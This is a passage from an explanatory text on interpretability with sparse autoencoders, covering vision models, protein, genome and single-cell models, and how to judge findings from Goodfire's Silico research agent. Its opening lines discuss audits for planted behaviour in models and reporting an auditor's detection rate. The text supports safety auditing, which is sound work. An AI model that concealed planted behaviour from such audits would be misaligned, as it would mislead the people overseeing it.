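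The report of an audit that finds nothing should therefore list the layers, tokens, prompts and training data that the auditor examined, and those left out. It should also give the same auditor's success rate at finding several kinds of planted behaviour with the same tools, because readers need that rate as the value of $d$ in the formula.

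## Finding and checking concepts in vision models

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer, much as a language model does for each token. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Researchers can train an SAE on these activations the same way they train one on a language model's activations.

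The results are easier to look at because a platform can display a latent's activations as a heat map over the picture. In a model with a 16-by-16 grid, each latent has 256 activations per image, one for each cell. People have also labelled large collections of photographs with objects, outlines and details such as the pattern on a bird's belly. These labels are a partial ground truth because they record what is in a picture, while the model may represent other properties or divide the same ones up differently.

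### From a latent to a brush

SDXL-Turbo is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It needs only one to four steps. Eleven of its blocks bring in information from the text prompt, and Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on what four of those blocks add to the residual stream. To place a concept in one part of an image, they add a latent's direction $\mathbf{f}$ at chosen patches:

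$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is what the block would normally add at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edit, which is zero outside the chosen area.

To test such edits, the researchers generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". Another model outlined the animal in each image. To turn the bunny into a pig, they subtracted the bunny's main latents inside its outline and added the pig's. A good edit brings the image closer to the new prompt and changes little else. On eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE latents did this better than neurons or whole activations copied from the other image. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved somewhere else instead. But copying whole activations also worked very well, so a successful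 edit is not strong evidence for the SAE's dictionary in particular.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a drawing tool, Paint With Ember, built on the block where SDXL-Turbo settles an image's overall composition. Its SAE has 10,240 latents, and hundreds are active across a typical image, which is too many to edit by hand. The tool therefore groups them. It puts the latent activations in a table $S$, with one row per patch and one column per latent, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

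$$S \approx WH$$

$W$ records how strongly each group is present in each patch, and $H$ records which latents make up each group. Using three to eight groups usually gave the most intuitive result. For example, one image split into "galloping horse", "grassy field" and "background trees".

When a user paints with the horse, the software raises the horse's values in $W$ at the patches under the brush. Multiplying $W$ by $H$ gives the latent activations, which the SAE's decoder converts into activations for the block. The rest of the model turns those into pixels. Dragging the horse moves its values to other patches, and changing its row in $H$ changes what kind of horse appears. This works even without a text prompt.

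The groups are needed because no single latent represents a whole cat's head. The SAE has separate latents for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around a face. Painting with the whole group produces a cat, but using only its strongest latent produces an odd creature.

Goodfire labelled the latents by steering the model towards each one and showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet three of the resulting images. These labels describe what a latent adds to an image, whereas most labels for language SAEs describe what makes a latent fire. The labels are often misleading for latents that represent position, because steering towards these latents still produces a picture of something. One such latent fires only in the four corners of the image, and another fires along the top edge.

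A successful edit proves that adding a latent's direction at a particular block makes, for example, a cat appear in a particular place. It can also narrow down what the latent means. When Goodfire painted a latent for "hands on face in distress" onto a monkey, the monkey raised its paws and did not grow human hands, so the latent seems to represent the gesture. But, as with steering in language models, a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally uses the latent. To test that, a researcher would generate a cat from a prompt, ablate the latent and check whether the cat disappears while the rest of the scene stays the same. A good-looking result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the later layers were trained to produce realistic images and may compensate for a poor direction.

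### Changing what a recognition model detects

CLIP is a recognition model trained to match images with captions. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured whether each SAE latent for CLIP responds to one kind of thing. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured using a second vision model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. When 71 people compared sets of images from two latents, their majority choice matched the score 79 percent of the time, and 93.5 percent when the two latents' scores were far apart.

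The best SAE latents scored up to 1.00, compared with 0.01 for the best of the plain values in CLIP's activations. The study calls these plain values "neurons", but they are not MLP neurons. The gap exaggerates the improvement. The widest SAEs had 64 times as many units to pick the best from, and a latent that fired on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The average also leaves out images on which a unit is at its minimum. This removes most images for an SAE latent, which is usually zero, but almost none for a plain value. A more informative result is that about 90 percent of latents beat the plain values when the SAE had no more units than the original activation.

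The team then steered LLaVA, a chat model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and turned up a latent for pencils. The poem gradually became about pencils. When they turned down a knife latent, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils. It left them out when the latent was turned down further, but still described a cutting board and strawberries.

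In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a classifier's predictions by editing SAE latents. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay, and the SAE's example images suggested that one latent represented blue feathers. When they suppressed that latent, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so the change could not come from information the SAE had lost.

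In a second test, they used DINOv2, a model that learned from images without captions. They trained a simple classifier to name the material or object in each patch from the model's activations. Suppressing a sand latent across the whole image changed the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the others almost unchanged. Like the patching test for carrying digits in addition, both experiments check for a particular wrong answer, but they do so on chosen examples. A stronger test would count how often the predicted change occurs across many images of blue jays, and how often suppressing an unrelated latent by the same amount causes the same change.

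Stevens and colleagues also found a CLIP latent for Brazil, which fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu. The closest DINOv2 latent fired most strongly on lamps. The researchers conclude that captions taught CLIP about countries and that DINOv2 has no comparable representation. The claim about CLIP is plausible, but the one about DINOv2 is harder to support from one dictionary, since a concept can be in the activations without having its own latent.

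### Anchoring the dictionary to real images

Vision SAEs, like language SAEs, learn different dictionaries when trained from different random seeds. Many dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well, and the starting weights affect which one training produces. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by training each kind of dictionary four times on the same images. They paired the directions from two runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. In one example, the second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another.

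Their remedy is to build every direction from real activations. They reduce the training data to 32,000 typical activations, called centroids, and define the dictionary as:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

$C$ holds the centroids. Each row of $W$ has no negative numbers and adds up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of centroids. A latent for rabbits might be 70 percent a typical ear and 30 percent a typical face. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets a direction move slightly away from that average, which the team needed to match the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs. These are their results for DINOv2:

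| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Archetypal SAE with the correction | 89.3% | 0.927 |
| Convex matrix factorization, an older method | 55.5% | 0.933 |

The improvement comes with almost no loss of accuracy, but some of it may result from how the runs are initialized. In the published pseudocode, the centroids are fixed and every direction starts at one of them, so runs that share centroids also share a starting dictionary, much like the Gemma Scope SAEs that shared a seed. Recomputing the centroids from different images for each run would be a harder test.

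Dictionaries that agree between runs can still be wrong, so the team tested whether SAEs could recover the individual objects in collages of four, such as gems, taken from sets of 9 to 20. The best archetypal latent for each object detected it with about 95 percent accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81 percent for TopK. The TopK figure is worse than it looks because, with 20 possible objects, each one is missing from 80 percent of the collages, so a detector that never fires would be right 80 percent of the time. The test was made easier by giving every SAE exactly as many latents as there were objects.

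### Different tasks, different concepts

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and asked which latents matter for three tasks. Each task uses a linear classifier or predictor on DINOv2's activations, so a latent's importance is its average activation multiplied by its direction's effect on the output.

Naming the object in an image drew on a wide range of latents, whereas the top 50 latents for outlining objects all fired along edges. To find out what the latents for estimating depth respond to, the team removed particular clues from images, for example by blurring away shadows. These latents fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and smooth areas. Hundreds of other latents fired only on registers, which are extra positions that belong to no patch, and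 seemed to represent properties of the whole image such as lighting or motion blur.

The team also found patterns that don't fit the picture of many sparse, nearly independent directions. Three latents fired across the whole dataset and encoded a patch's position. Some pairs of latents pointed in opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. The directions clustered together more than random ones would.

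They propose that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, each a blend of a few typical examples. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If so, pushing an activation too far along one direction would make it unrealistic, and steering towards a typical example would work better. They say their results are consistent with this proposal but don't prove it.

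The clustering is the weakest part of that evidence, because an archetypal SAE encourages it. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the archetypal SAE's directions scored 5.9 on a measure of how many dimensions they spread across, while TopK's scored 141.6. The activations of patches from one image also lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface, even after the team removes position information. This observation uses no dictionary, so the archetypal SAE can't have influenced it.

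### Comparing latents with human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) checks more directly what latents mean. It first matches latents to labelled attributes, allowing several latents to cover one attribute, and counts the attribute as detected if any of them fires. This suits a concept whose varieties are split across latents, but not one that needs two latents to fire together, such as "stripes" and "belly" for a striped belly.

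A latent could still match a label only because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labeled attribute, so the team made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from plain to striped, the "plain" latents should switch off and the "striped" ones should switch on. In tests on CLIP and DINOv2, the team's matching and image-pair scores were the only measures that reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. SAEs with larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the edited images, so a user who looked only at the matching score would choose too large an SAE.

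Researchers can also use labelled image collections to test how well a latent detects a category. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a test that uses six collections, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions. Latents are chosen using 50 images per category and then tested against every available image from the other categories, so each category is rare in the test, as it would be in real use.

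### Medical images and robots

In medicine, researchers hope to use sparse autoencoders to replace an unreadable activation with a short list of findings that a doctor can check. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten latents recovered up to 87.8 percent of the full representation's performance. Losing at least 12 percent of the performance could be worthwhile if reading ten latents lets a doctor notice that one responds to a hospital's stamp on the scan rather than to the disease.

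Robot models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *SteerAct* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at a task, picks the latent whose activity over time best separates them, and uses that latent's recent activity to control the steering. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a simpler SAE method as a baseline. The baseline trains an SAE for each task, measures how average latent activations differ between two contrasting sets of examples, and combines the differences into one steering direction.

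Choosing one latent based on only a few attempts is risky. Suppose a robot succeeds five times and fails five times, and the SAE has 10,000 latents unrelated to success. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten attempts have the highest activations, so each latent has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the successes first. About 40 latents would separate the attempts perfectly by luck. A higher success rate on new attempts would be useful evidence if steering with the chosen latent beat both no steering and steering with a randomly chosen latent.

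### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where a latent fires, but the latent may represent something elsewhere in the image. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fired almost everywhere except on the animal. The heat map alone would make it seem that the classifier relies on the background. But when the team removed the animal from the image, the latent stopped firing, so it depended on the animal. This can happen because attention moves information between patches, so a patch of grass can carry information about a nearby rabbit.

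Even a correctly placed heat map may not show what a latent represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two latents that fire on nearly the same regions of the same bird photographs, though one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To tell such latents apart, they turn a latent up or down and use a decoder to convert the edited activations back into an image. One latent seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but its top images also fitted a tail pose or a bird in flight. Turning it up made the tail whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

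They tested this by giving GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asking which of two similar images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3, a later version of DINOv2, on one collection of bird photographs:

| Evidence about the latent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
| Strongly activating images with heat maps | 66.3% |
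| The same, plus edited images | 68.2% |
| The same heat maps, plus images with low activation | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

When the team fed the edited images back through the model, a patch latent changed in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, so the visible change may not always correspond to the latent. Images on which the latent barely fires raised the heat maps' score by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the edited images. A platform can also display these low-activation images without training a decoder.

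## Finding biological knowledge and new hypotheses in biology models

Biology models learn from sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein model reads a chain of amino acids and usually learns by filling in hidden ones. A genome model reads DNA one base at a time and predicts the next base. A single-cell model reads a cell as a list of its genes and how active each one is. Researchers can train an SAE on any of these models, with an amino acid, a base or a gene in place of the token.

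People can't read a protein the way they read a sentence, so a latent's top examples mean little on their own. Researchers can compare them with databases such as Swiss-Prot, which records where proteins bind metals, which family they belong to and which parts have a known function. Its curators worked without the model, so their annotations can serve as an independent, though incomplete, check on what a latent represents. If no database covers a prediction, a laboratory can test it by changing a gene or protein and measuring what happens.

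### Known biology, database gaps and new facts

Different kinds of "discovery" can need very different evidence. Suppose a latent fires on zinc fingers, a common structure in proteins that bind DNA. If it fires on the ones labeled in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, the model has learned known biology, which is a finding about the model. If it also fires on a zinc finger that the curators missed, the latent can help correct the database. But another database may already list that zinc finger, in which case biologists knew about it. To establish a new biological fact, researchers would have to use the latent to make a new prediction and then confirm it by experiment.

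### How many matches chance produces

To find out what latents mean, researchers usually compare every latent with every annotation. With 30,000 latents and 400 annotations, that is 12 million pairs. Suppose a pair counts as a match if chance would produce agreement that strong only once in 10,000 comparisons. A dictionary with no connection to biology would still produce about 1,200 matches. If the researchers found 3,000 matches, about 40 percent would probably be due to chance.

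The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of pairs. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5 percent, the threshold would have to be 1 in 240 million, which would also rule out many real matches. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the share of matches that are false. It sorts the pairs by p-value, which is the probability of such a strong agreement by chance, and finds the largest $k$ for which:

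$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, $m$ is the number of pairs and $q$ is the acceptable share of false matches. The $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values count as matches. If 3,000 of the 12 million pairs pass with $q$ at 5 percent, the threshold is 1 in 80,000, and chance would account for about 150 of the 3,000 matches.

Researchers can also choose matches using half of the proteins and test them on the other half. Of the 1,200 chance matches, only about 0.12 would be expected to pass the original threshold again. This works only if the two halves are separate. Proteins come in families, and if near-copies of one protein are in both halves, a chance match can pass twice.

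Neither remedy removes matches that are real but trivial. Disulfide bonds form between cysteines, so a latent that fires on every cysteine will match the annotation "disulfide bond" far better than chance, even if the model has learned nothing about bonds. Researchers also need to compare latents with simple sequence statistics, such as the amino acid at each position or the fraction of G and C in a stretch of DNA.

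### What protein models have learned

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents each on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, a small protein model. They compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts at five activation thresholds, or about 22 million comparisons per layer. A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set of 25,000. They describe no step to keep related proteins in the same set.

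Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the model's "neurons", meaning the individual numbers in an activation. Most of this gap comes from the SAE having 32 times as many units as the 320 neurons in each layer. In the best layers, 25 percent of latents and 14 percent of neurons passed. The range of concepts is better evidence for the SAE, since the latents covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15, although a larger set of units has more chances to cover each concept. The test also missed any neuron that represents a concept by becoming strongly negative, because it counted only high values as firing.

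The control with a randomised model gave a much clearer result. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of their latents matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. In language models, latents from random networks can get good labels just by responding to single words. The Swiss-Prot concepts were evidently harder to match by responding to single amino acids.

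A latent can respond to something narrower than its label suggests. One latent fires on only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a group of enzymes in which the relevant region is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, which raises the recall to 1. This is sensible for a latent that responds to one part of a region, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" then describes where the latent fires rather than what it responds to.

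The researchers also tested whether some latents influence the model's predictions. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three latents fired on this pattern. When the researchers turned these latents up at a single glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later, as hypothesized. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

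Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. They found many latents that respond to a single protein family, such as one for the central helix of beta-lactamases. For each latent, they looked up the family of the protein that activated it most and tested whether the latent could detect other members. Testing one family per latent leaves far less room for chance matches than searching all families. They also grouped proteins at 30 percent sequence identity before splitting the data in two, to limit the overlap between the parts.

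The team then trained linear probes on the latents for four tasks and examined the latents with the largest weights. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the full activations, and better at predicting secondary structure, the local folding of a protein into shapes such as helices. For proteins that end up in the cell's nucleus, the top latents fired on nuclear localisation signals, the known sequences that direct proteins there.

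The explanation was less impressive for a probe that predicted the temperature at which a protein unfolds. In the middle layers, the most important latents simply recognised individual amino acids, such as glutamine, whose absence was already known to be associated with stability at high temperatures. Counting amino acids could therefore explain much of the probe's score, which on its own might suggest that the model understood protein stability. The SAE was useful here because its latents showed how simple the signal was.

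Larger dictionaries and longer lists of concepts make the matching problem worse. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, compares 16,384 latents with 9,276 concepts, or about 152 million pairs. A latent gets a label only if it predicts the concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for every latent in a dictionary of the same size, but this does not show that every latent has a clear meaning. In *InterPLM*, fewer than 20 percent of latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and Liu, Lei and colleagues report in *ProtSAE* that the units of protein SAEs often mix several concepts.

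### Genes and viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute. Its training data contained 9 trillion DNA bases from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how Goodfire and Arc Institute trained SAEs on several of the model's layers. They focused on layer 26 of 32 because its latents looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. The main SAE had 32,768 latents.

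To find a latent for a known concept, the team compared each latent's activations on DNA with and without the concept, then examined the latents that differed most. Some latent will always differ most, so the result has to be checked on new sequences. The team did this well in one case. Cells read a gene's DNA in groups of three bases, so adding or removing a base shifts all the later groups and usually ruins the protein. The team used mutations at 100 places to choose a latent that fired after such shifts and after early stop signals, but not after milder mutations. They then scored it on 500 other sequences.

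Other latents marked the structure of human genes. Cells cut stretches called introns out of a gene's RNA copy and join the remaining pieces, called exons. The team found latents for coding regions, introns and both ends of an exon, and scored them on 1,000 human genes. For the start of an exon, they counted the first 25 bases as correct because that was roughly where the latent fired. The score therefore shows only that the latent fires near the boundary.

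They also applied these latents to a woolly mammoth gene that Evo 2 had not seen in training. This test is weaker than it sounds because the correct exon positions came from the matching gene in the African elephant, whose genome was in Evo 2's training data.

The best-known latent, number 19,746, fires on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The latent still fired when the team scrambled the spacers, which they took as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. That is plausible, but scrambled spacers no longer contain viral DNA, so they would be false positives for anyone using the latent to detect viruses.

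In *LAMBDA*, LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The latent fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others its signal was noisy or appeared in the wrong places.

| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional detection tool | about 0.79 |
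| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Classifier based on ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller model | 0.658 |
| The Evo 2 prophage latent | 0.636 |

A single latent from an SAE trained without labels identified prophages almost as well as a trained classifier, which is good evidence that Evo 2 has learned something about them. But Arc Institute and Goodfire used geNomad's annotations to choose the latent, and a biologist who wants to find prophages would do better to run geNomad.

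### Gene regulation or genes that vary together

Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, or because something else controls both. Biologists call the shared pattern co-expression. A model that has learned only co-expression can fill in missing values for an ordinary cell, but it may wrongly predict what happens when a researcher switches a gene off. This matters for drug development, where the aim is usually to find a gene that can be changed to produce the desired effect.

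In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for both biological knowledge and regulatory logic in two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the strongest activations and checked whether they belonged to the same known groups more often than expected by chance. The groups came from five databases, and Benjamini–Hochberg correction limited false matches. About 52 percent of Geneformer's latents and 31 percent of scGPT's matched at least one group, such as DNA replication or cell division.

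The paper also concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts, but this figure mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size. Kendiukhov trained a dictionary of 4,608 latents on each of 18 layers, for a total of 82,944, and almost all of them fired at least occasionally.

To test the influence of individual latents, Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated Geneformer latents to zero, one at a time. The median effect on the genes in a latent's annotated group was 2.36 times as large as the effect on other genes. Some of this difference is automatic, because zeroing a latent directly changes only the genes on which it was firing, and those genes had determined its annotation. The same test on scGPT found no difference (a ratio of 0.98), but it was not a fair test because it gave every gene the same activity level instead of its real one.

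To study regulation, Kendiukhov used data from an earlier laboratory experiment that turned down one gene at a time in human cells. Turning down a gene changed at least one latent for 92 of the 100 genes tested. The test included 48 transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. The latents that changed corresponded to the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48. If each factor had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, two or three would be expected to pass.

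All the cells came from one cell line, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on data that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. The best result was then 5 of 48. None of the three original factors was among them, which suggests that most of the successes were luck. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer, not the SAE. This seems likely, and a companion study of the models' attention patterns reached a similar conclusion, but the test was not very sensitive. The database lists only some of each factor's real targets, there were only 20 cells per gene, and all the dictionaries had the same size and sparsity. Still, a label such as "cell differentiation" does not show that the model has learned which genes control it.

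### Which studies checked for chance

The studies guarded against chance matches in different ways:

| Study | Protection against chance matches | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | A second set of 25,000 proteins | Plain activation values; a model with shuffled weights |
| Adams and colleagues | One family per latent; held-out proteins | Probes on full activations |
| *RumiFold* | Held-out proteins | An untrained dictionary |
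| Goodfire and Arc Institute, on Evo 2 | New sequences for some latents | Scrambled DNA for the prophage latent |
| *LAMBDA* | A latent chosen in advance; 80 genomes | A trained classifier; conventional tools |
| Kendiukhov | Benjamini–Hochberg correction | The 50 main directions of variation in each layer |

The most obvious gap is the lack of comparisons with simple sequence statistics. *LAMBDA* has the best example, but it tests the trained classifiers, not the latent. The team shuffled each stretch of DNA, which kept the proportions of the four bases but destroyed their order. The classifiers' MCC fell to between 0 and 0.13, so base composition explained little of their success. Researchers could run the same shuffle on a latent for every match they report, with very little work.

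### When a false alarm is a missing annotation

If a latent fires where a database has no annotation, the latent may be wrong or the database may be incomplete. Simon and Zou found a latent that fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short sequence found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and another protein database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the exception. Another latent led them to a missing annotation for peptidase S1, a type of protein-cutting region, which InterPro also confirmed.

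These are real corrections to Swiss-Prot, but the information was already in InterPro. A third suggestion goes further by proposing where enzymes with no annotated binding sites bind a sugar compound and magnesium. A latent fired on these enzymes and next to the known binding sites of a related bacterial enzyme, which Simon and Zou used as the basis for the proposal. They say it still needs validation.

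The examples do not show how often an apparent false alarm is really a missing annotation. *LAMBDA* gives some idea of the rate for prophages. When the team scanned the 80 genomes with their trained classifiers, at least two models agreed on 305 regions absent from the reference data. The team reviewed them all by hand and judged only 22, or 7 percent, to be likely prophages. Another 92 were possible prophages, and most of the rest had weak evidence or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. The latent also fires on some unannotated regions, and Arc Institute and Goodfire found prophage-related genes in some of them. However, they chose the three regions with the highest activations, which may be unusually good examples.

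Missing annotations also make accurate latents look worse than they are, so *RumiFold* describes its label scores as lower bounds. But a researcher who attributes every apparent false positive to a missing annotation can never find out that a latent is inaccurate. It would be better to have someone check a random sample of the unannotated firings without knowing which latent produced them.

### An Alzheimer's signal from 81 people

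Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, comes closer to finding a new biological fact. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and its methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team tried to identify the signal the classifier was using.

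They trained an SAE on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

At this point, the finding was about the classifier and not about the disease. To test it separately, the team built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths. They had data from 81 people, about half of them with an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and started with seven length statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome. That is 2,478 candidates, or about 30 per person, so chance matches were a serious risk. They repeatedly resampled the data and kept the 11 candidates that the selection procedure chose at least 90 percent of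 the time. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from another study:

| Signals used | AUROC | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

In the second cohort, the interval for fragment length stays above 0.5, which suggests that fragment length carries some information about the diagnosis. But 25 people are too few to estimate this precisely or to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it does not simply detect any degenerative brain disease.

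Fragment length may also differ for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's, such as how the blood samples were collected. Goodfire acknowledges that such confounders could explain the signal and calls the work an early proof of concept. But in a customer story, it describes the same result as "identifying a novel class of biomarkers", which is too strong for the evidence. The SAE helped the team choose a promising hypothesis, and defenders of SAEs recommend them for this kind of open-ended search. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would need a much larger group of patients and controls whose samples were all handled the same way. They would also need experiments to find out why the disease changes the fragments.

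Other suggestions are at an earlier stage. Adams and colleagues studied which human proteins a line of hamster cells can produce, which matters for making drugs. The latent that best predicted failure fired on a site that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, so they suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the host cell's metabolism. They call testing such hypotheses a key next step. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that turning latents up or down while a model designs enzymes increases the enzymes' activity, as predicted by a second model. Confirming that increase requires making the enzymes and measuring their activity.

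Steering could be especially useful for DNA models, because users can't prompt them with written instructions. Goodfire says its work on steering Evo 2 is at an early stage and is considerably more complex than steering a language model.

### Explanations for 4.2 million variants

ClinVar is a public database of human genetic variants, and about 2 million of its entries have no known effect on health. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a project with the Mayo Clinic that predicts the risk of every variant in the database and provides a written explanation on request. This is Goodfire's largest biology project, and it does not use SAE latents.

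The system runs Evo 2 on the DNA with and without the variant. One probe uses the difference to predict whether the variant causes disease. Other probes, trained on known annotations, estimate whether it disrupts something specific, such as a site where the cell cuts and joins RNA. A language model then turns these estimates, the predicted risk and information about the gene into an explanation.

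The disease probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. It also did well on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. According to the abstract of *EVEE*, the preprint on this work, its performance carried over to laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations in four genes. These measurements are a valuable check because they don't depend on ClinVar's labels.

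Related proteins in the training data can inflate such scores, as they can with latents. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, describes a test of a separate Goodfire probe on 12,565 variants from proteins with no relatives in the training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.948, with uncertainty intervals twice as wide as Goodfire had first recorded. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the probe reads a protein model and covers only changes to a single amino acid. But a test that excludes related proteins is closer to what a doctor faces with a poorly studied gene.

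The evidence for the explanations is much weaker than for the risk scores. Another language model graded explanations for 154 well-studied variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the results from Evo 2. The probes seem to add useful information, but the grader may reward explanations that sound right, and variants with well-established effects are probably easier to explain than the 2 million uncertain ones. The annotation probes also cover only known mechanisms. Goodfire suggests that SAEs could help find unknown ones, and describes the explanations as hypotheses that need expert review.

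The laboratory results for the four genes support the risk scores, but they don't test whether the explanations are right. If the explanation is that a variant stops the cell from joining two exons, a laboratory can test it by putting the variant into cells and checking whether the RNA still contains both exons.

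## Judging a platform's report

A company that pays for an interpretability product usually receives a written finding, for example that one latent explains why its model fails on certain inputs. With Goodfire's Silico, an AI agent may have run the experiments behind that finding. The customer then has to judge work that perhaps no person has fully checked, and the company that made the tools benefits when the result looks good.

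### How Silico's agent works

Goodfire says the agent plans and runs experiments, returns results and learns over time. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes an earlier internal agent, Scribe, in more detail. Scribe is a language model with access to a notebook, a document in which code runs in short pieces while the model under study stays loaded. Scribe turns a question into a plan, writes and runs code for an experiment, looks at the numbers and plots, and decides what to try next. A person can then check the notebook, which contains the code, the output and Scribe's commentary. Another version runs without supervision, so several agents can work on one question at the same time.

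In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe the genome model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting latents. The agent picked out latent 2,812, which fires on the DNA for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and Arc Institute had already found this latent, so the result is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how often the agent reports false findings.

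Silico also began as an internal tool, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire's researchers wrote their working knowledge into the agent's instructions. Users can trace a result back to the work behind it, and they can share and copy whole projects. A customer who doubts a finding could therefore give an outside expert the project itself, not just the summary.

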